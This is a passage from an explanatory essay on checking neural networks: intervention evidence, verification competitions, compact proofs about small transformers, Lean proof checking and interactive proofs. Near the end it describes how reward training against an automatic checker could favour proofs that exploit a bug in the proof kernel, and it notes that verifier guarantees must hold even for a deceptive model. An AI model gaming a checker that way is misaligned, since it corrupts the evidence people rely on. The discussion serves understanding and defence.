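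In a second experiment, the models answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a prompt that asked only for the main character, the models answered "Simba" instead. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed a model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the patched neurons are the only ones that could have the effect.

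He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general theory of which claims interventions can settle. They consider the most similar mechanism for which a claim would be false, and measure how much evidence one intervention provides against it on average. If this amount, *D*, is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of at most α takes an average of at least

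ln(1/α) / *D*

interventions. For an error probability of 5% and a *D* of 0.01, that is about 300.

In one of their examples, two small systems have different wiring but the same relation between input and output at a certain delay. Recording only inputs and outputs at that delay gives a *D* of zero. Also recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct system after about 17 trials.

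He and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of attention heads that carries the answer in the task with John and Mary. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, and counted a group as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models that differed from one another only in random seed each needed two, and in each model exactly one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient.

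In this case, interventions left only one smallest circuit. But the result is about where the answer is, and the heads that carry a name to the output may not be the ones that determine which name it is. Ruling out smaller circuits also takes many interventions in larger models. In models of up to 7.6 billion weights, showing that some small group of heads is sufficient took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, while showing that no pair is sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000.

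These results, like a guarantee from test cases, hold only for the distribution the prompts came from. A model could use other heads, or another rule, on other kinds of prompts.

The simplest and perhaps most useful way for a developer to find out whether the half-chaining network really chains is to give it puzzles that need six rounds. Its answers would quickly distinguish chaining from counting, without her having to look inside the network. Looking inside helps if she hasn't thought of counting. She could find a neuron whose value follows the number of conditionals, which would give her a reason to try long puzzles in which that number is misleading. She doesn't have to know that counting is the only explanation of the neuron, because she is testing the network's answers.

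## Formal proofs about a trained network

Puzzles that need six rounds of chaining could expose the half-chaining network, but no number of correct answers would prove that a network chains correctly on every puzzle. A proof about the network's weights could establish this. Such a proof needs a specification of exactly which outputs are acceptable and a domain, the set of inputs the claim covers. It also needs a bound computed from the weights and an argument that the network can't do worse than that bound.

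Suppose a network with two neurons takes a number x between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. The specification is that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

Trying a thousand values of x would not prove this, because there are infinitely many others. We can instead calculate limits on the neurons' outputs. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This limit is correct but too weak, because the two neurons are never positive together. We can get a tighter limit by splitting the domain at 0. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

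Programs called verifiers do the same for larger networks by calculating limits layer by layer and splitting the domain where the limits are too loose. Some describe the possible values at each layer with a zonotope, a shape that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus independent movements along fixed directions. A zonotope can represent two neurons rising and falling together, which separate limits for each neuron can't.

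The number of cases can double with every neuron, so 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. If they work as intended, they never prove a false claim, but they may fail to prove a true one.

### One neighbourhood or every input

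Most work on verification concerns local robustness, the claim that the network's output is the same for every input near a particular one. For images, "near" usually means that no colour value differs by more than a small amount, such as 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The first classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier also proved that no change of up to 2 steps could alter the correct answer. The second, wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved this for only 60.3%. The wider network may not be any less stable, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the first. The 66.0% and 60.3% figures come from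 a sample of test images, so estimating the rates for new images still requires statistics.

Local robustness is weak evidence that a network uses a good rule. If "near" meant replacing one adjective with another, the network that counts conditionals would be very robust, because this change never affects the count. Its wrong answers would therefore be as stable as its right ones.

Researchers can prove claims about whole ranges of input values when a network has few inputs. One set of problems in the competition comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Another set, cersyve, requires a safety property to hold in every state a controlled machine can be in. Its networks have two to six inputs and only a few thousand weights.

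Language models have far too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier may have to try all of them if it treats the model as a black box. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a domain with a compact description, such as all the sentences that a simple grammar generates.

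### What verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition compared thirteen verifiers on 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (about 94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) for the earlier figure, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

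The 94% comes from problems that people submitted for a competition with time limits, so it doesn't show how often verification would succeed on networks in general. A deliberately simple verifier settled 46% of the problems, so many of them were fairly easy. The largest network had 138 million weights but appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each.

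Formal proofs about language models have so far covered only parts of older models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on where attention heads attend in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. These limits apply only to attention and hold only near individual inputs, so they don't guarantee anything about the text the model generates.

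Verifiers are programs and may contain mistakes. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers say they created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so although they can reject a claimed proof if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, a false proof could go unnoticed if nobody finds one. To catch such errors, one of the organisers contributed problems with known answers, and the α,β-CROWN team contributed some with hidden counterexamples. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that another program can check.

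Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of each step when it runs the network. A proof may therefore fail for the network in use when an output is extremely close to the limit.

### A network that finds the largest number

Verifiers mostly work from a network's structure and don't require a description of the rule it learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the rule makes a proof shorter.

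The networks were 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, that were trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, they got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

The networks find the largest number in two steps:

1. **Attend to larger numbers.** From the last position, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below. If the sequence contains 30 and 31 and two much smaller numbers, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets most of the rest.
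2. **Copy.** Each number that the head attends to raises the score of the same number as an answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

The copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 has no larger number. The last number also affects the scores directly, bypassing the attention head, but this effect is small. The order of the numbers hardly matters either.

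Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form

average score over the distribution *D* ≥ *b*,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every sequence is equally likely. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that for any weights whatsoever, the program's result is never higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

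With this design, a mistaken explanation will make the bound loose, but the bound will still be true. The explanation only helps in choosing which calculation to try, and the argument holds for every network of this form, including ones that work differently. The proof also doesn't require the explanation to be the only one that fits.

### Shortening the proof

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the sequence makes the proof at least 64 times as long.

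The next proof relies on how attention combines information. Take the sequence 10, 31, 20, 15, and suppose we want to rule out the wrong answer 30. Each number contributes some amount for or against 30 over 31. If 10 favours 30 more than 20 does, replacing the 20 with a second 10 can only make a mistake more likely. If 20 favours 30 more, replacing the 10 with a second 20 has the same effect. So if the network gets both 10, 31, 10, 15 and 20, 31, 20, 15 right, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it must also get the original right.

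Gross and colleagues therefore had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these. They call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler sequences that stand in for it.

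To shorten the proof further, they needed the explanation of what the network does, which let them avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number far below the largest gets very little attention whatever the last number is, so it should hardly matter which small number it is. The sub-cubic proof therefore treats all such numbers together and assumes the worst effect that copying any of them could have. It takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

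This proof also uses a trick to avoid contradictory assumptions. Suppose two parts of a network each depend on whether a number is odd or even:

| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| First part's contribution | 0 | 10 |
| Second part's contribution | 9 to 11 | −1 to 1 |

The total is always at least 9. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives only −1, because the first part's minimum of 0 occurs when the number is odd and the second part's minimum of −1 occurs when it is even. The trick is to move the second part's average, which is 10 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, into the first part. The first part then always contributes 10 and the second at least −1, so the bound is 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

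In other versions, Gross and colleagues replaced whole tables of numbers inside the network with simpler approximations. The table that determines attention has 64 × 64 entries, but a single pattern, the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The table below gives averages over the 151 networks. "Free numbers" is the paper's measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct.

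| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic, attention and direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The true accuracy is the same in every row. The sub-cubic proof is shorter than the cubic one by a factor of 16, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower, which is a poor tradeoff for a network this small. The reduction in length would grow with the vocabulary, and the advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ sequences, so brute force would be infeasible, while the cubic proof would be only about six times as long as it is with four.

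For most purposes, a test would be more useful here than the sub-cubic proof. Testing a random sample of 3,000 sequences would typically support a claim of more than 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain and doesn't depend on which sequences are sampled.

### Why the bounds collapse

Researchers often test an explanation by replacing everything it leaves out with average values and checking that the network still works. A proof can't do this because the omitted parts might behave differently on some inputs, so Gross and colleagues have to set them to whatever values would do the most damage.

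The worst-case error can be far larger than any error that actually occurs in the network. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 values, and our explanation gets each of them wrong by 1, but we don't know whether each is too high or too low. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel and the total is typically off by about 10. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is off by 100. If a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such totals, its typical error is about 100 and its worst-case error is 10,000. Each further layer multiplies the ratio of worst-case to typical error by ten.

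Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The attention table is the product of several smaller tables, and approximating that product directly causes only a small error. But when they approximated each smaller table and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. One version that used a crude limit for the direct path guaranteed only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

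With a better explanation, a proof has to assume the worst about less of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit the explanation more closely, with attention that depended more purely on size. The guarantee is therefore a useful measure of how good an explanation is, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising method because such proofs account for many of the virtues of a good explanation. But Gross and colleagues suspect that deep networks often have no short explanation of why small errors cancel. If so, even a perfect understanding of a large model's main algorithm would not be enough for a short proof.

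Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock face. These networks have an MLP, which the network for finding the largest number lacks, and the team looked for a bound on it that takes little computation. They found that its neurons together approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, a task for which two teams had published contradictory explanations. They used their own explanation to construct a proof that was about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. All these networks are still small enough to check on every input,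 so nobody yet needs the proofs to find out how accurate the networks are.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with compounding errors by replacing guarantees with heuristic estimates, which treat the unexplained parts as typical instead of assuming the worst. In the example with 100 errors, an estimate would put the total error at about 10 unless someone found a reason to think the errors line up.

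The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing such estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) showed that such estimates can beat testing in one setting, where the task is to find a network's average output when its inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

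If a neuron outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, its average output can be calculated without running it. For an input that follows a standard bell curve, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is again close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the averages at each layer, how strongly the neurons vary together, and further quantities called cumulants that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

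In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the method reaches a given average error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a somewhat different kind of neuron from the one in the experiments.

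The advantage over sampling was larger for rarer events. This could matter greatly for safety, because an estimate based on the distribution of values inside the network might detect a risk that no feasible number of tests would reveal.

However, all these networks had random weights. Errors in a random network are mostly unrelated, so assuming that they cancel is reasonable. Training adjusts the weights together and could make them line up in ways that an estimate misses. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. Their theorem also concerns the average error over many random networks, so even for random networks it doesn't guarantee that the estimate for a particular one is close.

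### Circuits with guarantees

Verifiers can also check explanations of a network, such as a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines a circuit and the full network into one larger network, in which both receive the same input. A verifier can then prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount anywhere in a region of inputs, rather than only on a sample.

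They tried this on small vision networks. A program started with the full network and removed components one at a time as long as the outputs stayed close enough. One version checked closeness on sample images, and the other used the verifier to check it for all images in a neighbourhood of the samples. The table gives averages over 100 batches of images. For every circuit from the second version, the outputs stayed close enough throughout the neighbourhood.

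| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Components, sampled / verified | Time, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

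Circuits that matched the network on the sample images often failed on slightly different images. Adding one to three components usually prevented this, but the verified circuits took thousands of times as long to find.

A second guarantee concerns patching, in which researchers test a circuit by setting the rest of the network to chosen values, usually zeros or averages. A circuit may pass the test only because of that choice. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for any values of the other components that some input in the region could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits they found using zeros or averages met this standard.

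The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. This turns out to have several meanings, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, A and B, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise:

- Component 1 copies B.
- Components 2 and 3 each copy A.
- Components 4 and 5 are each 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1.
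- Component 6 is always 0.

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals B. The circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 fails if it loses any single component, so a program that removes components one at a time would stop there. Yet removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which is enough alone. Components 2 and 4 also make a correct circuit, and removing any part of it breaks it, but it is still larger than the smallest correct circuit.

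Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time can't get stuck in the first way if adding components never breaks a working circuit. They also give conditions on the input and patching guarantees that ensure this. To find the smallest circuit, they use a slower method that looks for groups of components where every working circuit must include at least one component from each group. In some runs, this method proved that the circuit they already had was as small as possible.

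Even complete proofs of agreement don't make an explanation unique. In the toy network, component 1 alone gives the right output for every input, and so do components 2 and 4 together. In the vision networks, each circuit is guaranteed to match the network only near one batch of images. A circuit that matches the network perfectly will also reproduce its mistakes.

### What nobody can specify

All these methods need someone to state in advance what the network should do. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, or to solve logic puzzles about Alice, where the right answer is whatever chaining gives. In some engineering problems, at least part of the specification comes from physics. For example, one set of problems in the competition concerns networks that plan the output of power stations, and the verifier has to prove that the plan nearly satisfies the equations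 for the flow of electricity.

People can't write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so local robustness requires only that similar images get the same label. Another set of problems in the competition concerns networks that generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance. The specification requires the distance in the picture to match the chosen one, but a second trained network measures the distance in the picture. A proof therefore shows only that the two networks agree, and the picture could still be wrong if both have learned the same mistake.

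Language raises the same difficulty. In the competition's safeNLP problems, a small network has to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and had a language model turn each into a list of numbers. They drew the smallest box that contains these lists. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. But the box may leave out phrasings that nobody generated, and it may include points that correspond to a different question or to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

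Most of what people ask of AI systems is harder to specify than this. Nobody can state in mathematical terms which diagnoses a scan supports, or which conclusions follow from a newspaper article. A developer could specify that a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 1, and perhaps prove that they do, but the forecasts could still be bad. Heuristic estimates also need a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as an error. Wu and colleagues mention board games, simulated physical environments and formal mathematics as areas that have such descriptions. In formal mathematics, a proof checker already applies an exact standard to each proof, whatever system wrote it.

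## Checking each conclusion instead of the rule

Proof checkers let us rely on a model's conclusions without justifying the model's rule. We let the model reach conclusions by whatever pattern it learned in training, and accept only those that pass an independent check. If the network that counts conditionals answers "yes" to a puzzle about Alice, we ask for a proof. If the proof passes, the answer is right even if the network got it by counting.

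### A short proof in Lean

Lean lets people write both a mathematical statement and its proof as code. Here is a puzzle about Alice in Lean:

```
theorem alice_is_calm (Kind Happy Calm : Prop)
    (fact  : Kind)
    (rule1 : Kind → Happy)
    (rule2 : Happy → Calm) :
    Calm :=
  rule2 (rule1 fact)
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three statements about Alice. The next three lines give the premises, with a label for each. "Calm" on its own line is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "if Kind then Happy" is a function that turns any proof of Kind into a proof of Happy. Lean's core, called the kernel, works through the last line from the inside out:

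1. `fact` is a proof of Kind, and `rule1` turns proofs of Kind into proofs of Happy, so `rule1 fact` is a proof of Happy.
2. `rule2` turns proofs of Happy into proofs of Calm, so the whole line is a proof of Calm.
3. The theorem claims Calm, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If someone skips a step and writes `rule2 fact`, the kernel rejects the proof, because `rule2` needs a proof of Happy and `fact` is a proof of Kind. It also rejects affirming the consequent. Someone with a proof of Happy can't use `rule1` to get a proof of Kind, because `rule1` only goes from Kind to Happy.

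Mathematicians rarely write every step of a long proof. They use programs called tactics to search for the missing steps. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make an invalid one pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same is true of a language model that writes Lean proofs.

### What the checker takes for granted

Anyone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it relies on three things.

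The kernel consists of several thousand lines of code, and a mistake there could cause it to accept a false proof. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof checker with a similar design. Programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs, so a false proof would have to get past each of them.

Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms in addition to the kernel's rules. Users can add more, and Lean can list the ones that a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether a proof has gaps, because Lean treats a gap as an extra axiom. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) points out that inconsistent assumptions can prove any claim. A program showed that the assumptions of the paper's own three proofs are consistent by finding a small model in which they are all true.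 No check that simple works for Lean's axioms. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain strong set theory is, but the consistency of that set theory must still be taken on trust.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and "*a* − *b* is never negative" is a theorem about natural numbers, though most readers would take it to be false. A theorem can also be empty. If its premises require a number to be greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

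### Completeness and soundness

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, developed a general theory of models that prove their answers. They call such models self-proving. A model receives an input *x* and gives an answer *y*. A verifier, which is a fairly simple program that people wrote, then asks the model some questions and either accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier should have two properties:

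- **Completeness:** there is a prover that, for every input *x*, can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover, Pr[ the verifier accepts *y* ] ≤ *s*.

The number *s* is called the soundness error. It is zero for the verifier in their experiment, which checks greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and a model can prove this by sending the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier calculates 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger.

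Suppose the model gives 1 as the answer instead. It would then have to send whole numbers *a* and *b* for which 212*a* + 159*b* = 1. No such numbers exist, because 212*a* + 159*b* is always a multiple of 53. The verifier would therefore reject this answer from any model, even a powerful one with full access to the verifier's code.

Other verifiers rely on chance. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, so it passes one round half the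 time and 23 rounds about once in 8 million attempts.

### One input and the average

Soundness, unlike a test score, covers every input and every prover. The guarantee therefore still applies if a user's inputs differ from the training data, the model has learned a shortcut, or the model is deceptive.

Amit and colleagues measure the model's success by its verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to an input drawn from a distribution *D*. A model with verifiability β is right on at least a share β − *s* of inputs from *D*. But verifiability is only an average over *D*. The network that chains for three rounds and then counts might prove nearly all its answers to short puzzles and hardly any to long ones. A user with a long puzzle would often get no proof, but she would know she didn't have one.

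Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer, but most of the answers it accepts can still be wrong. Suppose *s* is 1% and a model tries 1,000 very hard problems, solving and proving one and giving wrong answers to the other 999. The verifier could accept about ten of the wrong answers, so ten of the eleven accepted answers would be wrong. Trying again after each rejection has a similar effect, because each attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. A user who makes many attempts therefore needs a very small *s*. With the 23-round test, the expected number of wrong answers accepted among the 999 would be about 0.0001.

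### How often models can prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs, with these results in per cent:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8 | 60.3 |
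| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

The second model was right almost every time but failed to prove nearly two fifths of its answers. A user who insisted on proofs would have discarded hundreds of correct answers to avoid about a dozen wrong ones. Showing the models intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem, helped most. Models trained this way also proved some answers that needed more steps than any training example had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy steps. Training with rewards was much slower and took over a month.

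Greatest common divisors are easy to calculate without a model, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can work. Each model also learned only one task, and people had to design a verifier for it.

Shu and colleagues tested larger models on 100 harder cases. Some required a single certificate, some required several rounds of questions, and 24 used existing tools such as Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. In eight of the 40 multi-round cases, Sol found the right method but failed for another reason, such as not following the protocol. The researchers had selected cases that Sol could solve with hints and that at least one weaker model failed, so the scores don't indicate how often models can prove their answers in ordinary use.

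Similar methods can check claims about a whole model. In *PAC-verification*, which Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) extend in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, a verifier tests whether a learned rule is close to the best in its class, and can do so with less data than learning the rule would take. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, designed a way for an auditor to check a company's claim about its model's accuracy. For the auditor to detect an exaggeration of one percentage point, the company has to score on the order of 10,000 answers and the auditor only on the order of 100. This check covers only the model's average accuracy, so a patient can't learn from it whether the model is right about her.

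### When the verifier makes mistakes

These guarantees assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask how far they hold when the verifier is a person questioning a language model. One of their examples is checking the product of two large tables of numbers. A quick random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five tests at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

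Now suppose the person makes a mistake in 3% of the tests. If a mistake can turn a failed test into a pass, a wrong product can pass one test up to 51.5% of the time and all five tests up to about 3.6% of the time. Mistakes can also make a correct product fail, so it passes all five tests about 86% of the time and all ten only about 74% of the time. Running more tests catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

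Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the language model does, if someone can supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets a check wrong. These limits are hard to supply. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they did not measure human error. They also mention an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about single steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

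Language models are tempting verifiers because they can judge claims that nobody has stated formally. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train verifiers for such claims, for example to check whether code matches a description in English. Ideally, they want a verifier to do well even on its worst input. But a verifier trained on examples can do well on the worst of them and still do badly on other inputs.

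In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to difficult science questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged them. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right. The other answers were right about 30 percentage points less often, so Sonnet's overall accuracy was roughly 77%. Haiku's verdicts were informative, but nearly one in six accepted answers was still wrong. On a harder set of questions, with some weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were right no more often than rejected ones, and sometimes less often. Sedoc and colleagues say that formal guarantees do not transfer to such verifiers.

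Even when a proof follows strict rules, a model may misjudge it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on proofs with those of a formal system called Athena. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's correctly, while o3 judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's correctly. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better, but a higher score would still be an average over a particular collection of proofs. Because a learned verifier also relies on patterns learned from data, trusting it requires the same kinds of evidence as trusting the model it checks.

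### The 722 manuscripts

Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

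Lean can catch only some of these mistakes. A step with a sign error would fail the kernel's check, unless the wrong sign was in the statement itself. A statement that leaves out a necessary hypothesis is usually false and so can't be proved, but one with too strong a hypothesis may be provable and weaker than the manuscript's claim. Lean doesn't check citations. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

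OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of failures hardly matters for a result with a Lean proof, because a failed attempt on one problem doesn't weaken an accepted proof of another. It matters much more for results without Lean proofs. If the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 2% of the problems, there would be about 80 of them. If nobody had filtered any out, they could make up more than a third of the roughly 216 main results without Lean proofs.

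Independent checking has only begun. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs. Outside mathematicians would then have less to check and could concentrate on whether each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

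### From a learned rule to a written one

Someone who accepts a result because of its Lean proof has to trust Lean instead of the model, so the problem of justifying basic rules returns. Both steps in the proof about Alice use modus ponens, which Lean's programmers built into the kernel as the rule for applying a function. Any argument that the kernel is sound would be rule-circular.

Another verifier could check the kernel, but that verifier would need checking too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses the regress that results if every verifier needs its own verifier. A verifier that checks itself doesn't end the regress convincingly, since it could wrongly pass itself, as the counting network would. The paper also describes verifiers that people accept without justification, as mathematicians accept an axiom.

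Still, the problem is much smaller for Lean than for a neural network. The kernel has few rules, and anyone can read them. The same rules check every proof, so when someone finds and corrects a mistake, every later proof benefits. A language model has no such list of rules, and its developers may replace it within months. Lean won't satisfy a philosopher who doubts modus ponens, but most people who doubt a language model's proof are worried about something far less basic.

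Models may find mistakes in the checker. Developers now often train language models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which could favour a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel as much as a genuine one. Human mathematicians would rarely come across such a bug by accident, so the kernel's good record with their proofs is weaker evidence about proofs from a model trained this way. Checking important results with several independently written programs would help, since a proof that exploits a bug in one would probably fail in another.

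### Conclusions without a cheap check

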